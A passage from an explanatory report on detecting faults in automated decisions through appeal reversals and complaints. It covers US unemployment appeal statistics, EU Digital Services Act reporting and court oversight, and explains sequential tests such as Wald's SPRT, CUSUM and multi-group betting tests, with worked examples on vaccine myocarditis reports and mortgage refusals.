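The number 171 has no denominator, so it does not show how common a fault is. But an investigator can examine how a company's software makes decisions without knowing the error rate. Complaints can justify opening an investigation, and the company's records can then show how many people the fault affected.

### Reversal rates for US unemployment appeals

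US states run their own unemployment insurance and report their appeals to the Department of Labor. The department publishes each state's reversal rates, with separate figures for the first level of appeal and the higher level that reviews it.

The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* defines the reversal rate as the percentage of cases heard in which the appellant won. The appellant may be the claimant or an employer who thinks the state should not have paid. If the employer wins, the department counts a reversal even though the claimant has lost. The separate figures for claimants' appeals are therefore better for finding wrong refusals.

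The difference can hide a fault completely. Suppose a state hears 8,000 appeals from workers and 2,000 from employers each year, then installs software that refuses too many claims. Workers start to win more of their appeals, while employers win fewer of theirs because the state now approves fewer doubtful claims.

| | Before the new software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' appeals won | 2,400 of 8,000 (30%) | 2,720 of 8,000 (34%) |
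| Employers' appeals won | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 480 of 2,000 (24%) |
| All appeals won | 3,200 of 10,000 (32%) | 3,200 of 10,000 (32%) |

The overall rate does not move at all, although both of the rates behind it have changed.

Each published figure also covers a full year, ending with the quarter shown. This smooths out chance variation but makes a sudden fault harder to see. If the reversal rate for workers doubles from 25 to 50 per cent in one quarter, and the number of appeals stays the same, the annual figure rises only to about 31 per cent. If the fault continued, the annual figure would rise with each of the department's quarterly updates and reach 50 per cent after a full year.

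Michigan's MiDAS system is a natural test. The oldest figures in the department's list cover the year to September 2014, almost exactly the system's first year, so they provide no earlier baseline for Michigan. Someone could compare the state with others or look for older reports. Even with a baseline, the signal might have been weak, because only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings were appealed. The figures also combine fraud with ordinary disputes, such as whether a worker resigned or lost their job.

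The department's explanation of the measure does not set a rate at which a state must explain its results. A journalist or advice centre can use the figures to ask why one state reverses twice as many refusals as its neighbour, but the state can decline to answer.

### Online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to count their own reversals. The law covers decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, and software makes many of them. Users have at least six months after a decision to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the answer entirely to software.

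Platforms above a certain size must publish how many complaints they received, what the complaints were about, how long they took to resolve and how often the platform reversed its decision. They must also describe their use of automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms report twice a year and the others once. In the second half of 2025, platforms began collecting this data under a common template, for reports from early 2026 onwards. Before that, reversal rates could be hard to compare across platforms.

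The law also requires platforms to send the reasons for each restriction to a public database run by the European Commission, and to say whether they used automation. This is close to the case-level file that an outside monitor would want. Outsiders can use it to count the automated suspensions in one week, for example, but they can't calculate the reversal rate because the database does not link a decision to the result of a later complaint. Adding the outcome to each entry would make that possible.

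A user can also go to an out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator. These bodies cannot force a platform to follow their decisions, but the platform must engage with them in good faith. Each body reports the number and outcomes of its disputes to the regulator every year, and platforms publish how often they carried out the decisions.

The share of disputes that users win can be misleading because it may include wins by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, finds for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed content. Suppose a body decides 100 disputes and users win 60, 35 of them by default. Users have won 60 per cent of all disputes, but only 25 of the 65 (38 per cent) in which someone examined the content. The 60 per cent figure partly measures how often platforms fail to supply content. Like other reversal rates, neither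 figure measures how often platforms make errors.

Every two years the national regulators report on how well the dispute bodies, rather than the platforms, are working. The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms and can fine them, could use their reversal figures to look for faults. The law does not set a reversal rate at which it must do so.

### Courts that hear many appeals

US federal judges review thousands of decisions about disability benefits and immigration each year. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus (2018) argue that courts already find patterns in these cases, although judges usually describe their job as deciding the case in front of them. A judge who sees the same weakness in many decisions can identify an entrenched problem in the agency and press the agency to make a general improvement. Gelbach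 and Marcus call this "problem-oriented oversight", and they suggest simple ways for courts to analyse data from appeals so that this oversight relies less on individual memory.

In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that over one year his court had wholly or partly reversed the Board of Immigration Appeals in 40 per cent of 136 cases, compared with 18 per cent of 82 other civil cases in which the government was defending a decision. He also quoted earlier opinions criticising immigration judges' reasoning, so readers could see the kinds of error behind the percentage.

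The comparison is unusual because it includes a denominator and a baseline. At a rate of 18 per cent, the court would have reversed about 24 of the 136 immigration cases, rather than 54. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but the two groups involved different law and different people, so the baseline was rough. Posner also chose the baseline after seeing the immigration figure, which he called "staggering", and he had set no threshold in advance for how many reversals would be too many.

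Courts see only the cases that people appeal, and they have other limitations as monitors. Gelbach and Marcus found in an earlier study that federal courts differed greatly in how often they sent disability cases back, so a high rate may reflect a strict court, a careless agency or both. A court can also normally set aside only the decision under appeal. The Social Security Administration's history suggests that an agency can receive the same criticism for years without changing much.

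Besides publishing statistics, a court can bind an agency in later cases if it explains why a practice is unlawful and its decision sets a precedent. Precedent is better at correcting a wrong rule than a faulty data source, because faulty data can look convincing in any single file.

### How the bodies compare

None of these bodies has published a number of complaints or reversals that automatically triggers an investigation, so the table gives the number that prompted action in practice, where there is one.

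| Body | What it counts or collects | How a pattern comes to notice | Number that prompted action | What it publishes | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Review Tribunal | Appeals against federal decisions | Staff or members report it to the President | One decision in 2024; "multiple" applications in 2025 | Each notice | Minister or agency, within three months |
| AFCA | Complaints about financial firms | Staff spot a wider problem in a complaint | One complaint can be enough | Half-yearly totals and unnamed case studies | The firm, to AFCA and regulators |
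| Ombudsman Ontario | Complaints about public bodies | Similar complaints accumulate | More than 200 over five programmes | Investigation report | The ministry, which may reject recommendations |
| Dutch data protection authority | Complaints about the use of personal data | People complain, alone or together | 171 people in the Uber case | Decisions | The company, which can appeal to the courts |
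| US Department of Labor | Appeals heard and reversed in each state | Readers compare states or periods | None | Reversal rates, updated quarterly | Nobody, on the reversal rate alone |
| Platforms and dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act | Complaints, disputes and reversals | Regulators or outsiders study the figures | None | Yearly or half-yearly totals | The platform, to its regulator |
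| US federal courts | Appeals that reach a judge | Judges recognise a recurring error | 40 per cent of 136 cases in 2005 | Judgments | The agency, in the case decided and under any precedent |

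## Turning a stream of reversals into an alarm

The simplest automatic trigger is a fixed limit on one month's reversals. Suppose an insurer decides 50 appeals a month and reverses 20 per cent of them when its claims software works as intended. That is an average of ten reversals a month, and the insurer sets the alarm at 18. If the appeals are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching that limit while the software is working as intended.

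| Reversal rate | Chance of an alarm in one month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fault) | 0.6% | 13 years |
| 25% | 5.5% | 18 months |
| 30% | 22% | 4.6 months |
| 40% | 76% | 1.3 months |

The limit catches a doubling of the reversal rate quickly, but a smaller rise can go undetected for a long time because each month's count starts again from zero. Six months at a 30 per cent reversal rate would bring about 90 reversals where the insurer expects 60, a total that chance alone would almost never produce. Yet there is a 23 per cent probability that none of the six months reaches the limit of 18.

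The right limit also depends on the number of appeals. If appeals double to 100 a month and the reversal rate stays at 20 per cent, the insurer has a 73 per cent chance of a false alarm each month. If appeals halve to 25, even a 40 per cent reversal rate will trigger an alarm only about once in 800 months.

A percentage limit doesn't solve this. Eighteen reversals out of 50 appeals gives a limit of 36 per cent. With ten appeals a month, four reversals would exceed that limit, and a sound system has a 12 per cent chance of producing four or more. With 500 appeals a month, a lasting rise in the reversal rate to 30 per cent would reach the limit in only about one month in 500.

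Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found the same problem in alarms based on the cases entering a system. Financial firms often compare new cases with a reference group using the population stability index, and treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change. Singh drew every daily batch at random from the reference data, so any alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average. The index sorts cases into ten bands, and chance differences between the bands alone give it an average value of about 9 divided by the number of cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, which is close to the limit, and 0.045 for 200.

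### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A significance test accounts for the number of appeals. A 5 per cent test raises an alarm if a sound system would produce a result at least that high no more than 5 per cent of the time. But the insurer will run the test every month. A sound system has a 54 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 12) of passing all 12 tests in a year, so it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

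The insurer could instead run each test on all appeals since the system went live. Each test would then reuse most of the data from the previous one, so the results would be less independent and false alarms would build up more slowly.

| Number of 5% tests | Chance of a false alarm, new data each time | Chance of a false alarm, all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
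| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

The last column assumes equal batches and uses the normal approximation. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in 1969 and calculated exact probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes. Medical researchers were slow to take up their work. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit a two-page note by McPherson with explaining the problem to doctors. He showed that ten tests raise the false-alarm rate from 5 to nearly 20 per cent, and that testing at the 1.07 per cent level each time brings it back to 5. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the tests in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983) relaxed that requirement with limits that depend on when past and current tests take place, but not on how many will follow.

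These methods suit a clinical trial, which has an end. An insurer may use its software for ten years. If the insurer keeps applying an unadjusted 5 per cent test to all the data so far, it will eventually get a false alarm.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A sequential test keeps its guarantee against false alarms even if the insurer checks it after every appeal. *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to a 1929 factory inspection scheme by Dodge and Romig, in which inspectors drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Wald (1945) developed a general theory of such tests in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation in Wald's test, the tester accepts the starting hypothesis, rejects it or takes another observation.

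Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two possible reversal rates, such as a baseline of 20 per cent and a rate of 40 per cent after a failure. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. A reversal is twice as likely at the failure rate (0.4 ÷ 0.2), so each reversal multiplies the score by 2. An upheld decision is three quarters as likely (0.6 ÷ 0.8), so each one multiplies the score by 0.75. The score, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the outcomes so far are under a failure than under the baseline.

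The insurer also chooses two error rates. Let α be the chance of a false alarm, here 5 per cent, and β the chance of wrongly accepting the baseline during a failure, here 10 per cent. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18$$

and accepts the baseline if it falls to

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\frac{0.10}{0.95}=0.105.$$

Four reversals in a row take the score to 16, which is not quite enough. A fifth takes it to 32 and raises the alarm.

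The guarantee works like a fair bet. When the system is sound, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. Gamblers who start with £1 and play a fair game end with no more than £1 on average. If more than one in 18 of them stopped at £18, that average would exceed £1. The chance of ever reaching 18 is therefore at most 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent, however often the insurer looks. Stopping at the lower limit reduces it to about 5 per cent.

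Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test. In this example, if the true rate is 40 per cent, the sequential test needs about 25 appeals on average, compared with just over 40 for a test with a fixed sample. The proof applies only when the true rate is one of the two chosen rates, so it does not cover a rate of 30 per cent.

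### Page's cumulative sum

Wald's test assumes that the reversal rate is the same from the first appeal to the last. That assumption suits a batch of goods that is either acceptable or defective, but not software that works for a year and then fails.

Logarithms make the reason easier to see because they turn the multiplications into additions. A reversal adds ln 2, or 0.693, and an upheld decision subtracts 0.288. With a sound system, the sum falls by an average of 0.092 per appeal. If the insurer ignores the lower limit and keeps adding, the sum will be around −46 after 500 appeals. If a fault begins then, the sum will take about 440 more appeals just to return to zero.

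E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, according to the encyclopedia article *CUSUM*. *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective*, a paper on inspecting continuous factory output, had earlier treated several defective items in quick succession as a sign of falling quality. Page's method makes that idea precise. It uses the same additions and subtractions as Wald's test, but whenever the sum would become negative, the insurer resets it to zero:

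$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+x_n)$$

Here *S*<sub>n</sub> is the sum after appeal *n*, and *x*<sub>n</sub> is 0.693 for a reversal or −0.288 for an upheld decision. The insurer raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, which is 4 in this example. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of upheld decisions can't build up a negative balance that would delay the alarm for a new fault.

A short run shows how it works:

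| Appeal | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upheld | 0 |
| 2 | Reversed | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upheld | 0.41 |
| 4 | Upheld | 0.12 |
| 5 | Upheld | 0 |
| 6 | Reversed | 0.69 |
| 7 | Reversed | 1.39 |
| 8 | Upheld | 1.10 |
| 9 | Reversed | 1.79 |
| 10 | Reversed | 2.48 |
| 11 | Upheld | 2.20 |
| 12 | Reversed | 2.89 |
| 13 | Upheld | 2.60 |
| 14 | Reversed | 3.30 |
| 15 | Reversed | 3.99 |
| 16 | Reversed | 4.68: alarm |

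At appeal 5 the sum would have been −0.17, so the insurer resets it to zero. The alarm comes at appeal 16, after the sum has come close to the threshold once before. The last time the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the trouble began, here just after appeal 5.

This run is unusually fast, because the insurer reversed eight of the last 11 decisions. At a steady failure rate of 40 per cent, the average gain per appeal is

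$$0.4\times0.693-0.6\times0.288\approx0.105.$$

Dividing the threshold of 4 by 0.105 gives a detection delay of roughly 38 appeals. This estimate is slightly too high because the floor at zero cancels some of the falls. A fuller calculation gives about 33 appeals, or three weeks at 50 appeals a month. An agency with four appeals a month would wait eight months for the same evidence.

When the system is sound, a false alarm occurs on average once every 800 to 900 appeals, roughly, or about every year and a half for this insurer. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of real errors.

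The CUSUM works less well for smaller rises. A monthly limit of 15 reversals would produce false alarms about as often, and both take around 90 appeals to detect a rise to 30 per cent. The sum climbs on average only when the reversal rate exceeds 29 per cent, because the insurer chose its steps to detect a rate of 40 per cent. To detect a rise to 30 per cent, the insurer would instead add 0.405 for a reversal and subtract 0.134 for an upheld decision. Even then, the average gain at that rate is only 0.028 per appeal, so small rises take many more appeals to detect. An insurer that doesn't want to choose one failure rate can use MaxSPRT, a 2011 extension of Wald's test that tests for any rise above the baseline.

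### When the baseline is wrong

All these figures assume that the insurer knows its baseline, that appeals are independent and that the mix of cases is stable. Appeal data often break all three assumptions.

If the true baseline is 25 per cent and the insurer thinks it is 20, false alarms will come about every 260 appeals instead of every 800 to 900. An insurer can easily make this mistake, because an estimate based on 20 reversals in 100 past appeals has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,000 past appeals, the margin is 2.5 points.

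The mix of cases can move the baseline too. Suppose the insurer normally reverses 10 per cent of appealed theft claims and 30 per cent of appealed water damage claims. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 20 per cent. If nine in ten appeals concern water damage after a wet winter, the rate rises to 28 per cent, even though the software works as before.

Hospitals have the same difficulty, since a doctor with many elderly patients will see more deaths. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* describes how David Spiegelhalter and colleagues used Wald's test to monitor doctors. They showed that it could have helped identify Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered his patients, well before he was discovered. Their 2003 tests were risk-adjusted, meaning that they took into account how likely each outcome was for the particular patient.

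The insurer can do the same by giving each type of claim its own steps. A rise from 20 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds of a reversal by 2.67. If the insurer looks for the same increase in the odds for every type, the steps are:

| Type of claim | Baseline reversal rate | Reversal adds | Upheld decision subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 10% | 0.827 | 0.154 |
| Average claim | 20% | 0.693 | 0.288 |
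| Water damage | 30% | 0.575 | 0.405 |

A reversed theft claim adds more to the sum because it is more surprising. The wet winter no longer pushes the sum up, since upheld water damage claims now subtract more. But adjustment can also hide a fault if the software has always mishandled water damage claims, because the 30 per cent baseline already includes its mistakes.

### Late appeals, campaigns and court rulings

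An appeal may take months, so this month's reversals mostly concern old decisions. Suppose a software update raises the reversal rate for new refusals from 20 to 40 per cent. Three months later, 30 per cent of the appeals the insurer decides concern refusals made after the update. The overall reversal rate is then 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20, or 26 per cent. The sum starts to climb only at 29 per cent, so on average it is still falling. It won't rise until nearly half the appeals concern the new refusals.

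To fix this, the insurer should date each reversal by the original decision and keep a separate sum for decisions made after the update, so that old refusals don't dilute the new ones. But the first appeals to finish may not be typical, as with the first cases HMRC closed in its Child Benefit check. The insurer should therefore compare new appeals that finish within 90 days of the refusal with earlier appeals that also finished within 90 days.

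Campaigns break the assumption that appeals are independent. If an advice centre helps 12 people with strong cases and they all win, the sum reaches 4.16 by the sixth reversal, whatever the software did. The insurer could count linked appeals as a single case, so the whole campaign adds only 0.693. But if all 12 people lost money because of the same outdated price list, the insurer would miss the kind of cluster it wanted to find. It is better to keep two sums, one with linked appeals grouped and one with them separate. If only the separate sum raises an alarm, someone should read the 12 files.

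A court ruling can suddenly change the reversal rate. If a court decides that insurers must accept photographs as proof of damage, reviewers may start to reverse half of all refusals, including some from years ago. The date of the original decision also helps distinguish a ruling from a faulty update, because a ruling raises reversals for old and new refusals at once, while a faulty update raises them only for refusals made after it.

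For refusals made before a ruling, the insurer can sensibly adopt a higher baseline and start the sum again. For later ones, it first has to check that its software follows the ruling. Otherwise it will treat unlawful refusals as normal, much as the Australian departments did when tribunals kept rejecting averaged income.

Complaints usually arrive sooner than reversals, but their number depends on how many decisions the operator makes. HMRC's weekly calls were informative because they were measured per active enquiry. A CUSUM can also use complaints per decision. Suppose an agency normally gets 5 complaints per 1,000 decisions and wants to detect a doubling. Each month it multiplies its complaints by 0.693, subtracts the number it expected, and adds the result to the sum. With 10,000 decisions it expects 50 complaints, so 80 complaints add 5.4. With 20,000 decisions it expects 100, so 80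 complaints subtract 44.6. The complaints CUSUM needs its own threshold because even an ordinary month changes the sum a lot.

### When true outcomes are late

Researchers who monitor machine-learning models face a similar shortage of evidence because they must wait for each case's label, meaning its true outcome, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a "blind period", which lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years for medical predictions.

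During this period an operator can still watch incoming cases. Solozobov tested such monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change in the kind of transactions, but failed when the transactions looked the same and only the correct answer had changed. It would also have missed the fault in the Australian benefit cancellations, where the law had changed but the cases had not.

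*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels can keep an alarm from going off. In a simulated mental health application, when labels were instant, an alarm based on true outcomes went off soon after the model began to fail. With realistic delays of months or years, it never went off during the simulation. Any method based only on true outcomes has this limitation, because it has no data until they arrive.

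Faster labels don't always help, though. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) studied systems that respond to signs of trouble by retraining the model, alerting staff or returning to an older version. Shorter label delays improved overall results on some data streams but made them worse on another. This may be less of a risk for a human monitor who reads the files before acting than for software that retrains itself.

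### When only some outcomes are known

Some labels may also be permanently missing. A lender learns whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but never whether those it refused would have. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe reoffending only among defendants it has released. Appeals leave the opposite gap, since they reveal mistakes only among people who were refused and then appealed. In both cases, a sequential test can guarantee few false alarms about the outcomes it receives and still give no information about the rest.

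One way to fill the gap is to predict the missing labels and check some of the predictions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used one true label and 15 predicted ones at each step. They used the differences between true and predicted labels to correct their estimate of the model's average error. Their method raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the average error since the start has exceeded an agreed limit. The false-alarm guarantee holds regardless of how often someone checks the results or how poor the predicted labels are.

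In a test with images distorted by increasing random noise, the model's error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method using only true labels. A method with no true labels never raised an alarm. In a test with a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels at about 530. Predicted labels saved some time, but most of the delay remained. The image test also allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

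Averaging errors from the start has the same weakness as Wald's test without Page's floor. If a model runs for 1,000 steps at a 5 per cent error rate and the rate then jumps to 10 per cent, the average takes another 667 steps to reach 7 per cent. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines predicted labels with a test designed to find the moment of change, and can also be used to select the cases where a true label is most needed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses no true labels, but its guarantees depend on assumptions that an operator would have difficulty checking without any labels.

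Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how an operator should spend a limited number of checks. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrong refusals from 20 to 40 per cent, and an auditor checks one refusal in 100. With the CUSUM above, 38 audits would take 3,800 refusals. The auditor can speed this up by checking every refusal as soon as a few look bad, but may first have to wait 99 refusals for the next check. Cao proves that no rule based only on earlier audit results can avoid that wait. When false alarms have to be very rare, the worst-case delay is at least about

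$$\frac{\ln A}{h}+\frac{1}{b}.$$

Here *b* is the share of cases checked while the system is sound, and *h* is the average gain per case, which is 0.105 in this example. *A* sets how rare false alarms must be, and its logarithm corresponds to the CUSUM threshold. With a threshold of 4 and checks on 1 per cent of cases, the formula gives 38 + 100, or 138 refusals. This is a rough illustration, because a threshold of 4 allows fairly frequent false alarms. The paper is a preprint, and language models helped develop its proofs, so the exact bound needs independent checking.

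An operator can shorten the wait for an alarm by letting a change in incoming cases trigger extra audits. The change alone is too weak to justify an alarm. Cao tested a model on income data from places that differed from California by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota. In Cao's method, a change in the cases therefore leads only to more audits, and the alarm depends on the audit results. The drawback is that a harmless change can trigger audits of nearly every case.

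Appeals could be used in the same way. The insurer might start auditing a random sample of refusals when its CUSUM reaches 2, and raise an alarm only if the audits also find too many mistakes. A campaign of strong appeals would then lead to some extra auditing, but would not raise an alarm without evidence from people who had never appealed.

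## Searching many groups for a cluster

A running sum (CUSUM) over all appeals can miss a fault that affects only a few of them. Suppose an insurer decides 500 appeals a month and normally reverses 100, including four of the 20 that concern motorcycle claims. A new rule then misreads motorcycle policies, and reversals in that group jump to 16 out of 20. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 70 million months. But the insurer's total has risen only from 100 to 112, and a system with no fault would reach 112 or more by chance in about one month in ten. The overall reversal rate is now 22 per cent, so a CUSUM that rises only when the rate is above 29 per cent would still tend to fall.

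The insurer could test each type of claim separately, but as with the 50 benefit offices, more tests mean more false alarms. The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests multiplied by the false-alarm rate of each (Neill and Moore, 2005, *Anomalous Spatial Cluster Detection*). If the insurer runs a 5 per cent test on each of 115 groups, it should expect nearly six false alarms in a single round.

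The number of possible groups also grows quickly. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, consider a data set with only four features, such as age, income, ethnicity and location, each with five values. If a group can combine any values of each feature, there are 923,521 groups. Testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 46,000 false alarms.

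The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It works because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances, even when the groups overlap. But it makes real faults harder to detect. If each of those 50 offices expects 10 reversals a month, a 5 per cent test of one office raises an alarm at 16. Keeping the rate at 5 per cent across all 50 requires a 0.1 per cent test of each, which raises an alarm only at 22. If a fault pushes one office's average up to 15, its chance of an alarm in a given month drops from 43 per cent under the first test to 5 per cent under the second.

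### Comparing a group's share of reports with its size

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply the correction to a sequential test, where it hampers detection much less. They imagine a database where people file reports when they think a system has harmed them. Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator knows nothing about people who were harmed but didn't report it. The administrator lists in advance the groups to watch, which can overlap, so a report from a woman of 30 may count for women, for people in their thirties and for women in their thirties.

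For each group, the test compares the group's share of the reports, *μ*, with its share of everyone the system has decided about, *μ*<sub>0</sub>. It looks for evidence that *μ* is more than *β* times *μ*<sub>0</sub>. The administrator chooses the multiple *β*, which is unrelated to the error rate β in Wald's test. If under-25s make up 10 per cent of an insurer's customers and *β* is 2, the test looks for evidence that they file more than 20 per cent of the reports.

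An insurer could treat each reversal as a report. But if young drivers claim more often and therefore receive more refusals, they will also make up a larger share of reversals than of customers, even if their refusals are as accurate as anyone else's. To test whether their refusals are less accurate, the insurer should use their share of refusals as *μ*<sub>0</sub>.

The main version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The score *ω* is the logarithm of the gambler's money, so it starts at zero. After report *t* it becomes

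$$\omega_t=\omega_{t-1}+\ln\bigl(1+\lambda_t(x_t-\beta\mu_0)\bigr),$$

where *x*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not. The stake *λ*<sub>t</sub> lies between 0 and 1, and the gambler has to fix it before seeing the report.

For the under-25s, with a stake of 1, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If 20 per cent of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share is lower, the gambler loses on average.

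The administrator flags a group when its score reaches

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{number of groups}}{\alpha}\right).$$

With 29 groups and *α* set at 10 per cent, the threshold is ln 290, or 5.67, which is reached when the gambler has turned £1 into £290. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever doing that is at most 1 in 290, for the same reason as in Wald's test. Across all 29 groups, these chances add up to at most 10 per cent, so the chance that the test ever wrongly flags any group is at most *α*, however long it runs and however often the administrator looks.

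The logarithm is what makes extra groups cheap. If half of all reports come from under-25s and the stake stays at 1, the score gains about 0.18 per report:

| Groups tested | Threshold (*α* = 10%) | Reports needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 29 | 5.7 | 31 |
| 115 | 7.0 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.1 | 88 |

The real test is slower because it has to estimate a good stake from the reports received so far. It raises the stake while the group keeps appearing in them and lowers it otherwise.

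Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler test that counts each group's reports. It flags a group when the count exceeds *β* times the expected number by a margin that allows for chance and repeated checking. They ran one version with a margin wide enough to guarantee the false-alarm rate, and another with a narrower margin whose guarantee holds only approximately, and only after many reports.

The basic proofs assume that reports arrive independently from an unchanging mix of people, although the paper explains that other models are possible. This assumption, like the one behind Wald's test, suits a fault present from the first day better than one that appears later. The administrator could start a new test after each software update, but would have to divide *α* among those tests too.

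### From reports to harm

The guarantee concerns who reports, which is not the same as who suffers harm. The link between them is the report-to-incidence ratio. Let *ρ* be this ratio for everyone and *ρ*<sub>G</sub> the ratio within the group. Let *RR* be the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}=\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\times RR.$$

A group can be overrepresented because its members suffer more harm, because they report harm more readily, or both. If the administrator assumes that the group's reporting rate *ρ*<sub>G</sub> is at most *b* times the average rate *ρ*, a group whose share of reports is at least *β* times its size must have a relative risk of at least *β*/*b*. In the paper's example, no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, and the test finds a group overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75. Its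 members therefore suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed value of *b*. In the earlier example, a fault wrongly refused 1,000 people in a rich district and 1,000 in a poor one, but the rich district filed 300 of the 330 appeals. If the districts are the same size, the rich one is overrepresented by a factor of 1.82. An administrator who assumed *b* was 1.25 would wrongly conclude that its residents were at greater risk.

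A second formula gives the actual rate of harm in the group, but it requires even more knowledge of how people report. Let *t* be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and *f* the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population. The share of the group that suffered harm is then at least

$$\frac{\beta-f}{t-f},$$

provided that *t* is larger than *f*. With *β* = 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, at least half the group must have suffered harm. The reports alone can't supply *t*, *f* or *b*. An operator could estimate *b* from a random audit, by comparing how many of the errors in each group had led to an appeal.

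### Vaccine reports in their real order

Dai and colleagues first tested the method on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order in which the national reporting system received them, so this sequence is real, although they analysed it years later. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and set *α* at 10 per cent. The first group that the betting test flagged was men aged 18 to 29, followed by boys and men aged 12 to 17. The dates are in 2021:

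| *β* | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

Later medical studies identified the same groups. The test probably flagged the second group later because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. An administrator could validly start with a low *β* and rerun the test on the same reports with a higher one. Here, an alarm at 61 reports could have become evidence of a threefold excess by report 80.

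Doctors had already noticed myocarditis, so it did not have to be picked out by the test. Without that hint, a monitor might have watched 100 symptoms in each of the 29 groups, which would have raised the threshold from 5.7 to 10.3. The higher threshold is less than double the original, but it would still have delayed the alarm.

The group sizes were also partly estimated. Official figures gave vaccination rates by age and by sex, but not by both together, so the authors multiplied the two shares. This is accurate only if the balance of men and women was the same at every age.

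Shuffling the reports 100 times showed how much the results depended on their order. With *β* at 2, the betting test flagged a group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles. The counting test did so in about 20 with the guaranteed margin and in all 100 with the approximate margin. Removing the Bonferroni correction made the tests only slightly faster.

### Mortgage refusals with simulated reports

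The second experiment is closer to automated decisions but relies more on simulation. It uses real 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders, along with the lenders' decisions. The Markup, a news organisation, had already found large racial disparities in that year's approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Nobody had collected reports from the applicants, so Dai and colleagues simulated who would report and put the reports in random order.

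They sorted applicants by race, sex and age into 115 groups, leaving out any that made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. A lender may have other good reasons to refuse such a person, so a refusal of this kind is a sign of unfair treatment but not proof that a particular decision was wrong.

In the simplest simulation, everyone refused a loan files a report, whatever their finances. In the other two, the chance of reporting depends on the applicant's debts. It either falls from 90 per cent for applicants with healthy ratios to 10 per cent for those with the worst, or rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The table gives the average number of reports that the betting test needed over 100 random orders:

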